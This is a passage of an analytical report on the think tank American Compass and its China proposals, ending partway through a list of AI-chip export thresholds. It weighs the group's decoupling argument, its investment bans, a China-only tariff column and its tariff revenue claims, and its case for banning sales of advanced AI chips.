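# American Compass on China: Economic Decoupling, AI Chips and the AI Race

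## Why American Compass wants to break economic ties with China

American Compass is a conservative think tank in Washington that works on trade, industry, labour, family policy and, increasingly, technology. Oren Cass, who had directed domestic policy for Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign, founded it in 2020, according to the University of Virginia's Karsh Institute. Senators Marco Rubio and Josh Hawley and Cass's friend JD Vance encouraged the venture, according to HSG Focus' *Oren Cass and the future of American conservatism*. The group disagrees with the Republican economics of recent decades. In American Compass' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Cass complained that tax cuts, deregulation and free trade had become "the only items on the menu".

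China was part of that quarrel early on. In Bateman and Cass's *Oren Cass* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast interview, Cass recalled giving Romney the standard Republican briefing on trade. Romney said that was fine, but asked what they were going to do about China. Cass looked for an answer and came away thinking that economists had barely considered the question.

The group now has powerful allies in government. Vance and Rubio, by then vice president and secretary of state, spoke at its fifth-anniversary gala in June 2025, and American Compass' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts roughly three dozen people from its network in senior federal posts. American Compass' *Our Mission* lists Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative in Donald Trump's first term, as a fellow. Congress has been slower to act. In *Last Chance for Republicans on China*, written for the American Enterprise Institute,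 Scissors (2026) warned that Republicans faced "near-total failure" on China legislation after two years of controlling the government.

### The terms and the argument

Decoupling means deliberately cutting economic ties between two countries, and American Compass calls its version a "hard break". The Biden administration's alternative was de-risking, which restricts a few sensitive goods and technologies and leaves other commerce open. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as a "small yard and high fence". In February 2026 Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that the United States needed to de-risk but did not want to decouple, according to Business Recorder's *Bessent says US, China could have very productive relationship* (2026). Bessent was a guest at the next American Compass gala four months later.

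The group set out its case in June 2023, in American Compass' *A Hard Break from China* (2023), a policy paper issued in its own name. Cass and Gabriela Rodriguez made the same case in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, and the group reprints part of their essay as American Compass' *Why Economic De-Risking Is Not Enough*. The paper's central term is economic sovereignty, which it defines as America's ability to "decide for ourselves the parameters of economic activity in our domestic market". The threat to it comes from the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs the People's Republic of China (PRC). The argument runs in five steps:

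1. The pursuit of profit serves the public only where the most profitable activity is also socially useful.
2. A state that controls its economy can make serving that state the most profitable activity.
3. Firms and institutions that do business there will follow the profit.
4. Case-by-case security review cannot stop them.
5. Separation is therefore worth what it costs.

Nothing in that list is military, which makes the position unusual. American Compass holds that the problem is "not only, or even primarily, one of national security". On this view, China's economic influence would still corrode American liberty and prosperity even if China disarmed and credibly gave up every ambition beyond its borders. Even perfect controls on military technology would therefore leave the main problem unsolved. By the same logic, the case for a break could end only if China's ruling party stopped steering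 the economy, so no arms agreement would be enough.

Few people in this debate dispute the point about markets. Axios' *Why it's so hard for the U.S. to derisk its China relations* (2023) reports that Sullivan was convinced laissez-faire policy had made the country less secure, and that most lawmakers in both parties agreed. The point also applies to countries other than China. Cass told Bateman that Germany, Japan and South Korea run trade surpluses nearly as bad as China's for the size of their economies, yet he wants balanced trade with those countries, not a rupture. The case for breaking with China in particular therefore depends on the claims about what an authoritarian state does with its market.

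### Do firms follow the profit?

Apple is the paper's strongest example. In 2016 the Chinese government shut down Apple's online book and film stores six months after their launch, and a patent ruling put iPhone sales at risk. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, travelled to China and signed a secret agreement, which the news site The Information later uncovered. Apple promised to help Chinese manufacturers develop advanced techniques, buy more Chinese components, work with Chinese universities and invest in Chinese technology companies. The commitment was worth $275 billion over five years, which American Compass calculates was more than Apple's revenue from China in that period.

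This is good evidence that Beijing can use access to its market to steer a very large American company. It is weaker evidence of how much Beijing changed Apple's spending, since the pledge doesn't show what Apple would have spent in China anyway. Similarly, General Electric formed a joint venture with the state-owned firm Avic to supply China's first commercial jetliner, and shared its most sophisticated aircraft electronics. Passing know-how, designs or equipment to foreign firms like this is called technology transfer. But Avic also builds China's most advanced military aircraft. A good part of the paper's evidence, including this example, is alarming because China has not disarmed, which weakens the "disarm tomorrow" claim.

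The cases about speech are stronger on that point, because China can intimidate a film studio without military force. American Compass argues that Hollywood adopts Chinese censors' standards to keep its access to Chinese cinemas, so American audiences see what the CCP will allow. When Daryl Morey, general manager of the Houston Rockets basketball team, tweeted support for Hong Kong's protesters in 2019, China cancelled sponsorships and broadcasts, and the league then cancelled its players' press sessions. Universities enrol more than 300,000 Chinese students, many of whom pay full price. One university depended so heavily on the money that it insured itself against a fall in Chinese enrolment.

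These are well-chosen anecdotes, and American Compass concedes that self-censorship is "almost impossible to either prove or prevent". It infers that hundreds of truths go unspoken for every apology that makes the news. That may be true, but the paper doesn't count the firms that earned money in China and spoke freely, so its cases show that the pressure exists and sometimes works, but not how much of American public life it affects.

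American Compass also depends on outside funding, so the same suspicion applies to it. Fox News reported that Qualcomm, BlackRock and Google, which all have deep business ties to China, helped pay for the group's June 2025 gala. The group's events director had worked for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and an economist on its advisory board also teaches at Peking University. Fox described none of this as illegal or unusual. Cass, American Compass and the three companies did not respond to its requests for comment. The closest thing to a reply is in Cass's letter in the March 2026 American Compass annual report, where he boasts that no other organisation could have both the Teamsters union and BlackRock "proudly sponsor" its gala. He offers this as proof of good faith and does not mention China.

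The sponsorship is relevant to whether the group follows the discipline it wants for others, and it gives readers a reason to check whether the group is softer on issues where a sponsor's interests are at stake. It doesn't affect whether the five steps are true. The sponsors are American companies, so the paper's proposed ban on Chinese funding of nonprofits would not apply to them. There is also some evidence that sponsors don't control the group's positions. In late July 2025, weeks after the gala, Cass signed a letter opposing the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, though Nvidia is not among the sponsors Fox named.

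Larger sums come from other donors. The Pinpoint Policy Institute (2026), a hostile critic, calculated that liberal foundations, including Hewlett, Omidyar and Rockefeller, gave at least $1.7 million in 2024, about 65 percent of the group's contributions. NOTUS's *Why Foundations That Back Progressives Are Funding a Leading Conservative Think Tank* also describes the Hewlett and Omidyar money as substantial. This funding is part of a dispute over how conservative American Compass is, which is a separate matter from China.

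### Why not review each deal?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign acquisitions only for national security risks. American Compass illustrates the limits of this review with the American company Icon Aircraft. A state-owned Shanghai investor began buying shares in Icon in 2015 and held a dominant stake by 2017. American shareholders who sued said the investor was planning to move Icon's technology to China. CFIUS found no unresolved national security concerns and let the takeover proceed.

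Export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods and technologies abroad or require a license for it, have a similar weakness. Over six months in 2020 and 2021, the Commerce Department licensed more than $60 billion in exports to the telecoms company Huawei and $40 billion to the chipmaker SMIC, both on its restricted list, and refused under 1 percent of applications. American Compass blames the default of allowing trade unless an official objects. It argues that most trade will then go through, and that companies will find ways around the restrictions on the rest.

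Jon Bateman had reached a different conclusion a year earlier in Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022). He argued that American law already gives officials vast discretion, because they need only cite broad ideas such as "national security" or "the public interest", and that they have used most of these powers at a small fraction of their potential. If he is right, officials had the power to act in the Icon case but chose not to, and a new presumption against all Chinese investment is not the only remedy.

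Bateman favours partial decoupling. He would put domestic investment first and restrict a technology only where China seems close to a lasting, strategically significant lead, to give that investment time to work. He worries that controls can hurt American innovators, discourage more activity than intended or fail, and that even a modest separation can set off rounds of retaliation that go beyond what the country can withstand. American Compass prefers "the blunt and the bold", and sees it as a benefit when regulation scares off investment.

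Later evidence partly supports American Compass on leakage. *The New Geography of America's China Dependence* (Hu and Lai, 2026) argues that de-risking has rerouted and hidden American dependence more than it has ended it. China's direct share of imports has fallen sharply, but many supply chains now pass through Vietnam, Mexico and India and still rely on Chinese parts and machinery. A hard break would leak by the same route, though. American Compass admits that a country importing from suppliers who all depend on China remains dependent "in a sense", but answers that Beijing would then have to cut off everyone to cut off America. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about embargoes, but a weaker one to concerns about factories undercut by Chinese subsidies.

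### What the break would leave in place

American Compass's proposed "hard break" would prohibit most investment in both directions, end joint ventures and raise tariffs, but it would still allow trade in ordinary goods. The group objects to the terms on which the two countries trade now. In 2022 the United States bought $537 billion of goods from China and sold it $154 billion, and American Compass says the United States covered the gap by handing over assets. The group would accept trade that balances, as long as policy shields the American market from Chinese distortions and vital supply chains run outside Chinese control.

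This allowance is in tension with the claim that firms follow the profit. Trade can balance because Americans buy less from China or because they sell more to it. Cass told Bateman that if China's purchases from America had grown as fast as its exports there, the surge of imports would have shifted American industry without hollowing it out. But more sales to China would give American companies more revenue there to protect. American Compass sees this danger in films and sport, where it would ban paid exports to China. It does not explain why an aircraft maker or a grain trader would be harder for China to pressure.

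### Is it worth the price?

Janet Yellen, Biden's treasury secretary, hoped for a growing China that "plays by the rules" and buys more from America. American Compass calls that naïve. It argues that sovereignty should come before efficiency, and admits that breaking ties will be expensive. The break has to go furthest where it is most expensive, because the goods that only China supplies are the ones that need another source. Nearly every measure "will fail the conventional cost-benefit analyses constructed by economists", but the group sees this as a fault in the analyses, which also rate trade with China as a great success.

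In the 2026 interview, Bateman suggested to Cass that the United States seems to lack the leverage to make China change course, and that pressing on would mean real pain and the loss of supply chains that are hard to rebuild. He asked whether that was simply the price. "Yes, that's the price that we have to pay," Cass replied, according to Carnegie's machine-made transcript, and he blamed the people who had pursued integration. Cass described the alternative as becoming a dependent client state of the CCP, though he admitted that this was an unfair paraphrase of Bateman, who had proposed nothing of the kind. Cass's better reply was that free trade with a state-run economy makes America's own markets less free, so a country has to choose between such trade and free markets at home. This is an argument against open trade with China, but it hardly addresses partial decoupling, which also restricts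 trade.

Conventional analysis may in fact be kinder to the hard break than American Compass expected. In Freedom Frequency's *The Cost of Decoupling with China*, from August 2026, the economists David Baqaee and Hannes Malmberg estimate that a gradual, predictable end to trade would lower long-run American consumption by about 0.6 percent. Their rule of thumb is

loss ≈ (spending on Chinese imports ÷ total US consumption) ÷ trade elasticity

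where the trade elasticity measures how easily buyers can replace Chinese goods. The ratio in brackets fell from 4.0 percent in 2018 to around 1.6 percent in 2025, so with the elasticity unchanged the loss today is 40 percent of what it would have been.

The estimate covers trade but not bans on investment and research ties. If Hu and Lai are right about rerouting, direct imports understate what America still buys from China, and a break that also cut off Chinese parts routed through third countries would cost more. Most importantly, the estimate assumes a slow, predictable break, and a sudden one costs far more. In *A Grand Strategy of Reciprocity* (2025), Cass himself complains that the Trump administration has swung between sharp decoupling and a grand bargain with Beijing, which is about the most expensive way to decouple.

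Other critics are gloomier, but they use different measures. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp decoupling would cost over $1 trillion in sales over a decade. That doesn't contradict the 0.6 percent, because lost sales are not the same as lost consumption. Lincicome (2026), in *The US Is Badly Losing Its Trade War with China*, objects that restrictions since 2018 have cost American companies and consumers a good deal and barely changed China's trajectory. He is right about the cost, but the objection about China's trajectory only partly applies to the hard break, which aims to protect the American market whether or not China changes.

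American Compass says that the alternative to a break with China "will cost far more", but gives neither a figure nor a unit. If the unit is money, conventional analysis is the right test, and the group has already conceded that test. If the unit is sovereignty, no loss of income could be large enough to count against a break, and the claim is no longer a comparison of costs.

The steps about behaviour are easier to test. Someone could compare companies that earn heavily in China with similar companies that do not. If the two groups spoke, invested and lobbied alike, that would be strong evidence against the claim that profit leads companies to promote the CCP's wishes in America. A break could also reduce the sovereignty it is meant to protect. China mined about 70 percent of the world's rare earths in 2022, and if Beijing cut off supply before other mines were ready, Americans would have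 fewer choices about their own economy. American Compass does not compare the two groups of companies, or the choices Americans would have with and without a break.

Cass has since given critics more specific claims to examine. In the Carnegie interview, he called the cost of the break an investment, a short-term loss accepted for a long-term gain, though that gain may not come. He also said that within a year or two of a serious economic agenda, voters should start to see domestic investment rising and companies building factories in America that had once gone overseas.

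## The rules it proposes for investment, technology transfer and trade

American Compass's 2023 paper proposes prohibiting capital flows, technology transfers and business partnerships between the United States and China except "in limited and clearly defined circumstances". This would reverse the current default, under which a deal can go ahead unless an official identifies a security risk. Investors would instead have to show that a deal qualifies for an exception.

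### What the law covers now

CFIUS can review deals that give a foreign buyer control of an American business or substantial influence over it. It can also review smaller investments that give access to sensitive information in critical sectors, and purchases of property near ports or military sites. It does not review passive stakes under 10 percent that give the investor no nonpublic information.

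The Commerce Department's Entity List covers foreign organisations that need a special licence to receive certain American goods. The Treasury keeps a separate list of Chinese military-industrial companies in which Americans may not invest. By a count that American Compass cites, the Entity List had 1,167 names in 2023 and the Treasury's list had 68, with only 14 on both. An American pension fund could therefore own shares in a company that an American manufacturer needed a licence to supply.

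American Compass would merge the lists and apply every restriction to every name on the combined list. This change would matter mostly for exports, because the group would ban nearly all investment in China anyway.

### Chinese money in America

The inbound investment rules depend on a new legal class, the Disqualified Foreign Investor, which covers Chinese nationals who are not permanent residents of the United States, entities based in China, and any other entity affiliated with or controlled by the CCP. These investors could not make the kinds of acquisitions CFIUS now reviews, form an American company or partnership, buy into private funds, or own property above some "reasonable threshold" of value. Anyone legally in the country could still buy a home. American Compass thought Florida and Texas had gone too far with land bans that also applied to permanent residents.

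The proposal would have blocked the Icon Aircraft takeover, which CFIUS let proceed, because the buyer was a state-owned Chinese company. Nobody would have needed to find a security concern. The shareholders' claim about moving technology to China was an allegation in a lawsuit, so the case is better evidence of what CFIUS disregards than of harm. American Compass also doesn't ask whether Icon could have raised the money elsewhere. Chinese firms have bought other American aviation companies too. The group cites a 2018 government report that they had acquired at least 11 since 2005.

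Suppose a fund in Shanghai provides 5 percent of the money in a Californian venture fund that backs AI start-ups, and gets no vote, board seat or technical information. Under the current rules, as American Compass describes them, this small passive stake is exempt from CFIUS review. If the Shanghai fund began receiving the start-ups' unpublished results, the exemption would no longer apply, but CFIUS would still have to find a security risk before blocking anything. The proposal would bar the Shanghai fund because of where it is based, and the ban on joining private funds has no minimum size, so even a 0.5 percent stake would be illegal.

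American Compass says that Chinese investors put nearly $10 billion into American private equity and venture funds over a decade, and that this lets them influence the funds and the companies those funds back. A truly passive stake gives no such influence. The better reason to ban passive stakes is that private funds disclose too little for outsiders to easily tell which stakes are passive.

The draft is looser for listed companies, probably by accident. Its ban on acquisitions uses CFIUS's definition of a transaction. Unless Congress removed the small-stake exemption from that definition, the same Shanghai fund could still buy 5 percent of an AI company on the stock exchange.

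Nationality would not disqualify a Chinese citizen with American permanent residence, who could buy the 5 percent stake. If the money came from a relative's company in Shenzhen, eligibility would depend on whether the CCP controls the investment, and the paper provides no test for that. American Compass admits that the law "will need to improve its capacity to determine who and what counts".

Permanent residence is also an odd place to draw the line, given the group's own claim that students with family in China increasingly censor themselves. A green card does not protect those relatives. A Chinese engineer who has spent eight years in California on a work visa could buy a house there but could not found a company. Immigration status is easy to check, which is an advantage over case-by-case review. But as a proxy for CCP control, it will catch some people who left China to get away from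 the party and miss others whom the party can still reach. Exceptions could fix part of this, but the paper's investment chapter has none for founders.

### American money and know-how in China

The rules would also bar Americans from acquiring equity, debt or real estate in China, and from forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner anywhere in the world. American exchanges could not list companies based in China. Index funds and mutual funds on those exchanges, or in public pension and tax-exempt retirement plans, could not hold shares that those companies list abroad.

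American Compass illustrates the danger to savers with Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company that raised $4.4 billion in New York in 2021. Chinese regulators banned it from app stores less than a week later, and within a year it had lost 90 percent of its value. The example shows that political risk in China can wipe out an investment, which is a reason to warn investors or demand better disclosure. The case for a ban on such investment has to come from the wider argument about Chinese leverage.

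American Compass proposes its strictest rule for technology. The United States and its allies restrict transfers of military technology through the Wassenaar Arrangement, and American Compass would apply the same framework to all technology transfers into China.

The group's main evidence here is the C919, the jetliner behind General Electric's venture with Avic. Its maker, the state-owned company COMAC, required foreign suppliers to form joint ventures with Chinese firms and hand over advanced technology. These terms are a good argument for a law instead of an appeal to corporate conscience, because a supplier that refused them could expect a rival to accept them and so had little reason to hold out alone.

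But some of those rivals are European. An American ban would stop American companies from offering their technology to outbid one another, but European companies could still take the contract. American Compass would ask allies for matching commitments and "proceed regardless of their participation". In aviation, General Electric could have lost the business under that approach while COMAC still got the electronics.

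American Compass accepts that some companies might leave the United States. The United States can't enforce its laws in China, so the ban would make businesses choose between operating in the United States and investing in China, and American Compass says Elon Musk would be welcome to choose China. It is less clear about existing investments. Americans held more than $1 trillion of Chinese securities when the paper came out, and the investment chapter has no timetable for selling them. That is a serious omission, because the low estimates of the cost of a break assume that it would be slow and predictable.

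### A new tariff column for China

American Compass would mostly use tariffs rather than bans for ordinary goods. China has had Permanent Normal Trade Relations (PNTR), the status that gives its goods the ordinary low American tariff rates, since Congress voted for it in 2000. Before that, presidents renewed the status every year, and Congress could vote to overturn the renewal. The 2000 vote removed the threat of higher tariffs without changing the rates charged on Chinese goods. Pierce and Schott (2016) link the removal of that threat to the 18 percent fall in American manufacturing employment between March 2001 and March 2007. They found no similar reaction in the European Union, where policy had stayed the same.

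If companies moved factories to China because they were certain about tariffs, a tariff written into law should discourage offshoring more than one that a president can bargain away. But it wouldn't necessarily bring the factories back, since Chinese suppliers have had two decades to build up skills and scale.

*Disfavored Nation*, an American Compass policy paper from September 2024, argues that it would be a mistake to revoke China's permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) status and do nothing else. That would move China into Column 2 of the American tariff schedule, alongside Russia, Belarus, Cuba and North Korea. Column 2 largely dates from 1930. Its rates average 30 percent, but uranium enters free, and the tariff is only 10 percent on cars and 21 cents a barrel on crude oil.

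The group would instead write a Column 3 for China alone, with a 100 percent tariff on strategic goods and 25 percent on everything else. Strategic goods would include military and dual-use items, advanced technology, whatever critical infrastructure depends on, and the key inputs to all of these. Officials would have to sort more than 10,000 tariff lines. The rates would then rise over five years:

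| Years after the law takes effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic goods | 10% | 25% | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Other goods | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |

The proposed tariffs would be added to those that Trump and Biden had already imposed, and nobody could apply for an exemption, even for critical minerals that come mainly from China.

American Compass bases the 25 percent rate on Trump's first-term tariffs, which cut imports of Chinese semiconductors by 72 percent and of Chinese auto parts by more than half. It bases the 100 percent rate on anti-dumping duties, which penalise goods sold below a fair price. Duties of 60 to 86 percent ended imports of Argentine biodiesel, but duties of over 180 percent cut imports of Chinese hardwood plywood by only three quarters.

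The plywood case is the more useful guide, because the trade is large and China is the supplier. Some of the group's other examples are tiny, such as 7,442 short tons of Brazilian steel plate, and buyers could turn to another country. Column 3 has to work on goods that may not yet have a supplier outside China. The broader record is also less encouraging than the group's examples. *Tariffs largely failed to curb reliance on China* (2026) reports that the Peterson Institute for International Economics found no significant fall in American dependence, though the article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper with an obvious interest in that finding.

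Part of the reason is rerouting through countries such as Vietnam and Mexico, which *Disfavored Nation* addresses better than the 2023 paper. Column 3 would apply to goods made in China, goods made mostly of Chinese content, and goods that Chinese-controlled companies make anywhere. Goods from a Vietnamese-owned factory that used 40 percent Chinese parts would still be exempt. American Compass concedes that the rule would require renegotiating other trade agreements, including the one with Mexico and Canada.

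### What would revocation cost?

The Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank that generally opposes tariffs, produced the most detailed critical estimate. *Economic implications of revoking China's permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) status* (Hogan, McKibbin and Noland, 2024) uses a model of many countries and industries that runs to 2040. It simulates revocation with no Chinese response and with retaliation in kind. In both cases, inflation rises, output falls and the economy never fully recovers.

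The projected loss is modest. Tariffs on Chinese goods would rise by about 38 percentage points, according to Agri-Pulse, a farm news outlet. Inflation would be 0.4 points higher in 2025, and GDP would be 0.22 percent, or $56 billion, lower in 2027. American Compass has always said that a break would be expensive, so it could accept these totals. The distribution of the losses is harder for the group to accept, because a policy meant to revive industry would shrink part of it. Output and jobs would fall most in agriculture, mining and durable manufacturing, and the trade deficit would widen. Retaliation would nearly double the projected losses in farming and durable manufacturing.

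The simulation does not fully test Column 3, because it raises tariffs to the old Column 2 level and prices respond in the first year, whereas American Compass would set different rates and phase them in over five years. In an August 2026 report, the US International Trade Commission (USITC) found that a five-year phase-in would avoid significant price increases in the early years, according to MLex's *USITC says revoking China trade relations would sharply increase goods tariffs* (2026).

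The commission's numbers also support the group's complaint about Column 2. Revocation would raise duties on manufactured goods by 28.8 percent (presumably percentage points), but on mining and energy products by only 0.8. Production would shift to Mexico, Vietnam and Taiwan, among other places. That would meet the goal of depending less on China but fall short of the goal of having more American factories.

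Other estimates differ even on whether GDP would fall. American Action Forum's *Estimating the Impact on the U.S. Economy*, from a think tank critical of tariffs, estimated that revocation would cut GDP by $15.9 billion and total exports by more than 17 percent. The Coalition for a Prosperous America (2026), which campaigns for domestic producers, told the commission that revocation would add $274 billion to GDP and 1.2 million jobs, and raise household income by about $1,624.

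Employment would rise by 1.2 million only if 1.2 million people who would otherwise not be working found jobs. If most new factory workers came from other employers, much of the gain would disappear. The coalition's estimated GDP gain is also nearly five times the size of Peterson's estimated loss, and it is hard to reconcile with production moving to Mexico and Vietnam. A small loss seems much more likely than a large gain.

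Balbontin and Ostertag (2026) also support revoking PNTR, but in *Comments to the US International Trade Commission*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, they say the government should limit how much this harms what they call national power industries. This advice is awkward for American Compass because many of those industries probably buy the inputs that Column 3 would tax at 100 percent. American Compass would allow five years for adjustment and no exceptions after that, and would invest heavily in domestic supply, partly with the tariff revenue.

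### Can the tariff raise money and end the trade?

American Compass expects tariffs on Chinese imports to raise more than $50 billion a year. The estimate assumes that imports from China fall by more than half and that the rest face a 25 percent tariff. In a later budget proposal, the group estimates total revenue of $300–500 billion between 2025 and 2034. It would spend the money on domestic production, research, a national development bank and relief for industries hit by Chinese retaliation, and might use some to reduce the deficit.

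Raising $50 billion from a 25 percent tariff requires $200 billion of imports. That looked plausible compared with the $537 billion imported in 2022, but direct imports have since fallen, and a further drop of more than half would probably leave too few to raise that much. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which like American Compass wants revocation, expects imports from China to fall by 82 percent and the tariff to raise only about $21.6 billion a year.

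A simple formula shows what the disagreement turns on. If Chinese sellers keep their prices unchanged,

revenue = t × M ÷ (1 + t)^e

where t is the tariff, M is the value of imports before it, and e measures how readily buyers switch away as the price rises. The trade commission's study of the first-term tariffs, which American Compass cites, implies an e of about 2. Suppose that held at much higher rates. A 25 percent tariff would cut imports by 36 percent and raise 16 percent of M. A 100 percent tariff would cut imports by 75 percent and raise 25 percent of M, which is the most that any rate could raise. So a high tariff could bring in a lot of money, but only because China kept a quarter of the trade.

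If new suppliers appear and e rises to 3, the 100 percent tariff cuts imports by seven-eighths and its revenue halves, so the policy raises less money as it becomes more effective. The commission found that the response did grow over time as importers found other sources.

American Compass acknowledges that the highest tariff rates may raise the least revenue. But its $50 billion figure omits the revenue that existing China tariffs would lose as imports fell. Those tariffs raised over $221 billion between 2018 and June 2024, or about $37 billion a year. Retaliation would reduce the total further. For general tariff increases, the Peterson Institute, in PIIE (2025), estimated a net gain of $1.6 trillion from a 10-point rise but only $791 billion from a 20-point rise, after allowing for retaliation and slower growth.

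Money that shrinks as the policy succeeds can pay for one-off projects such as mines and factories, but it is a poor way to fund a permanent institution or close a lasting deficit.

### What has become law by late 2026

China still has permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) with the United States. Senators Tom Cotton, Marco Rubio and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2024 that would create a China-only tariff column and set 100 percent rates on strategic goods, and members of both parties introduced similar legislation in January 2025. The newest bill, from Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, is further from American Compass's design. It would move China to Column 2 of the tariff schedule a year after enactment, according to IANS's *US Senator proposes ending China's normal trade status, raising import tariffs* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee requested the U.S.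 International Trade Commission's inquiry, according to USITC's *Effects on the U.S. Economy of Revoking China's Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2026), and the inquiry changed no tariffs.

Tariffs have risen mainly through presidential action, which makes them easier to reverse. Reuters reported in February 2026 that Trump's emergency tariffs had been ruled illegal. By August, Brookings' *The hidden tradeoffs of using Trump's tariffs as leverage with China* (2026) described a stack of tariffs under different laws, each with its own coverage and exemptions. This system differs greatly from a single fixed schedule with no exemptions.

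In November the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, ruled that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies justified action, according to USTR (2026). The proposed tariffs would hit the European Union as well as China, according to AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026). Mark DiPlacido, Chris Griswold and Trevor Jones, who wrote *Disfavored Nation*, had thanked Greer for sharing his perspective while they drafted it, and said this implied no endorsement. Their thanks are evidence that they had contact with Greer, but don't establish any influence.

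Tariffs on allies could also hinder American Compass's plan, which works much better if allies restrict technology too. Kennedy and Reade (2026), in *Section 301 Tariffs and China*, argue that the administration's new tariffs are making it harder for the United States and its allies to act together against China's non-market practices. Trump has recently moved towards more trade with China. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments announced proposed mutual tariff cuts. Rhodium Group estimates in *All Fun and Games?* (2026) that these cuts would raise annual American exports by $10.3 billion and Chinese exports by $11.0 billion.

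American Compass has fared better with its trade proposal to reduce or abolish the duty exemption for packages of Chinese goods worth up to $800. The tax law of July 2025 repeals the exemption for all countries from July 2027.

Investment law has moved towards American Compass's position but still allows investment unless a specific restriction applies. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has barred some American investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and AI companies and required investors to report others. Congress included a broader version in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Both cover only listed technologies, so Americans can still invest in Chinese industries such as brewing. Congress has not created a class of Disqualified Foreign Investors, and CFIUS still reviews Chinese acquisitions case by case.

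## The case for denying China advanced AI chips

American Compass generally opposes trade with China because of how the Chinese market affects American companies, but its argument on AI chips is about how American products help China. Its policy paper *Stop Selling the Rope: Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) calls for a ban on selling China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. The chips supply compute, the computing power that companies need to train and run AI models.

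The argument has five premises. First, compute brings economic and military power. Second, America and its allies control the supply. Third, nobody can separate civilian from military use in China. Fourth, chips sold to China are chips Americans go without. Fifth, when America sold China its technology in the past, Chinese firms displaced American ones.

### What compute buys

American Compass expects the benefits of AI to "directly scale with compute", so that the country with more chips gains more in drug discovery, logistics and manufacturing. More compute surely helps, but the group gives no evidence for the much stronger claim that the gains are proportional. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials, however much compute was used to design it.

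The military part of the premise is based mostly on China's own plans. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to "basically complete" its modernisation by 2035, and its strategists see AI as a rare chance to overtake the United States. One of the PLA's core ideas is to attack the links between American forces, such as satellites and supply systems, instead of fighting ship to ship. Finding those weak points during a battle requires processing information faster than people can.

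These plans are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of how many chips it needs. Missile guidance and target recognition take far less compute than training a leading AI model, so an army with priority access to the country's chips could probably equip itself from a small smuggled supply. A ban is better suited to slowing the training of large models and the spread of AI through the economy than to keeping AI out of weapons.

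### Who controls the supply

The second premise is the best supported. Three American companies account for over 75 percent of advanced chip design, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 80 to 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Two Korean companies and one American company make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. American Compass cites 22 notable Chinese AI models, of which only two were reportedly trained on Chinese chips.

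But several governments share control of this supply, and that control is useful only if they exercise it. China bought 70 percent of the older deep ultraviolet machines that ASML sold in 2024, and it is trying to make advanced chips with them by accepting more waste. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, has approved most applications to sell equipment even to Chinese companies on its restricted list.

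### Civilian and military use

Under its Military-Civil Fusion policy, the CCP draws on universities and private companies for military research, sometimes without their knowledge. American Compass concludes that any export of advanced AI chips to China supports the Chinese military. It cites a State Department official who said that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was helping the armed forces. It also cites reports that the PLA had repeatedly tried to obtain Nvidia's H20 chips, but these are weaker evidence because they come from posts on X by the analyst Michael Sobolik.

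The same reasoning would cover trucks and accounting software, which armies also use. Chips differ because an exporter can't see what a data centre in Shenzhen is running, and the centre's owner can switch the machines from one customer to another in seconds. A promise of civilian use therefore gives almost no assurance, though some sales are still more dangerous than others.

The emphasis on military danger is new. In 2023 the group called national security secondary. The two positions are compatible, since a country can have several reasons to restrict a product. But a credible agreement to limit military AI would remove much of the case for the chip ban without weakening the 2023 argument about economic influence.

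### Are Chinese sales American losses?

AI chips have been scarce. In early 2025 OpenAI delayed its GPT-4.5 model because it didn't have enough of them, and in August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "everything's sold out". While factories run at capacity, a chip for a Chinese customer uses memory and packaging that could have gone into a chip for someone else.

That someone need not be American, but the basic point holds up well. When Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China in November 2026, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said revenue would not suffer because the company had a backlog of orders for newer chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The point would no longer hold if supply caught up with demand.

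### Does history repeat itself?

American Compass sums up China's past behaviour as "Acquire → Indigenize → Dominate → Weaponize". China gets foreign technology through joint ventures or forced transfers, develops its own version, subsidises it until foreign competitors fail, and then uses its hold on the market for political ends. The group's examples are Huawei's lead in 5G networks and China's share of the world's solar panels (more than 80 percent), lithium-ion batteries (75 percent) and rare earth processing (90 percent).

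These are all industries that China came to lead. A fair test would also include industries where foreign companies have sold to China for decades and stayed ahead. For example, China has bought airliners from Boeing and Airbus for many years, yet its own C919 still depends on foreign suppliers. AI chips are arguably another such industry.

The pattern also begins with know-how, and a finished chip reveals much less of it than a joint venture or a factory machine does. So the history is good evidence for banning equipment sales but weaker evidence for banning chip sales. For chips, American Compass instead argues that American products would be a "bridge" for Chinese AI companies until Chinese chips are good enough.

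### The five measures

The group recommends that the government:

1. ban sales of advanced AI chips to entities based in China, along with remote use of chips located elsewhere;
2. ban sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, including deep ultraviolet immersion machines and their components;
3. give BIS more money for enforcement, since the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double its yearly enforcement budget;
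4. require location verification for controlled chips and equipment;
5. set up a secure channel for reporting smuggling.

The chip ban would cover every data-centre chip, plus any other chip that exceeds one of five limits. Two of the limits use total processing performance (TPP), the measure in American export rules:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

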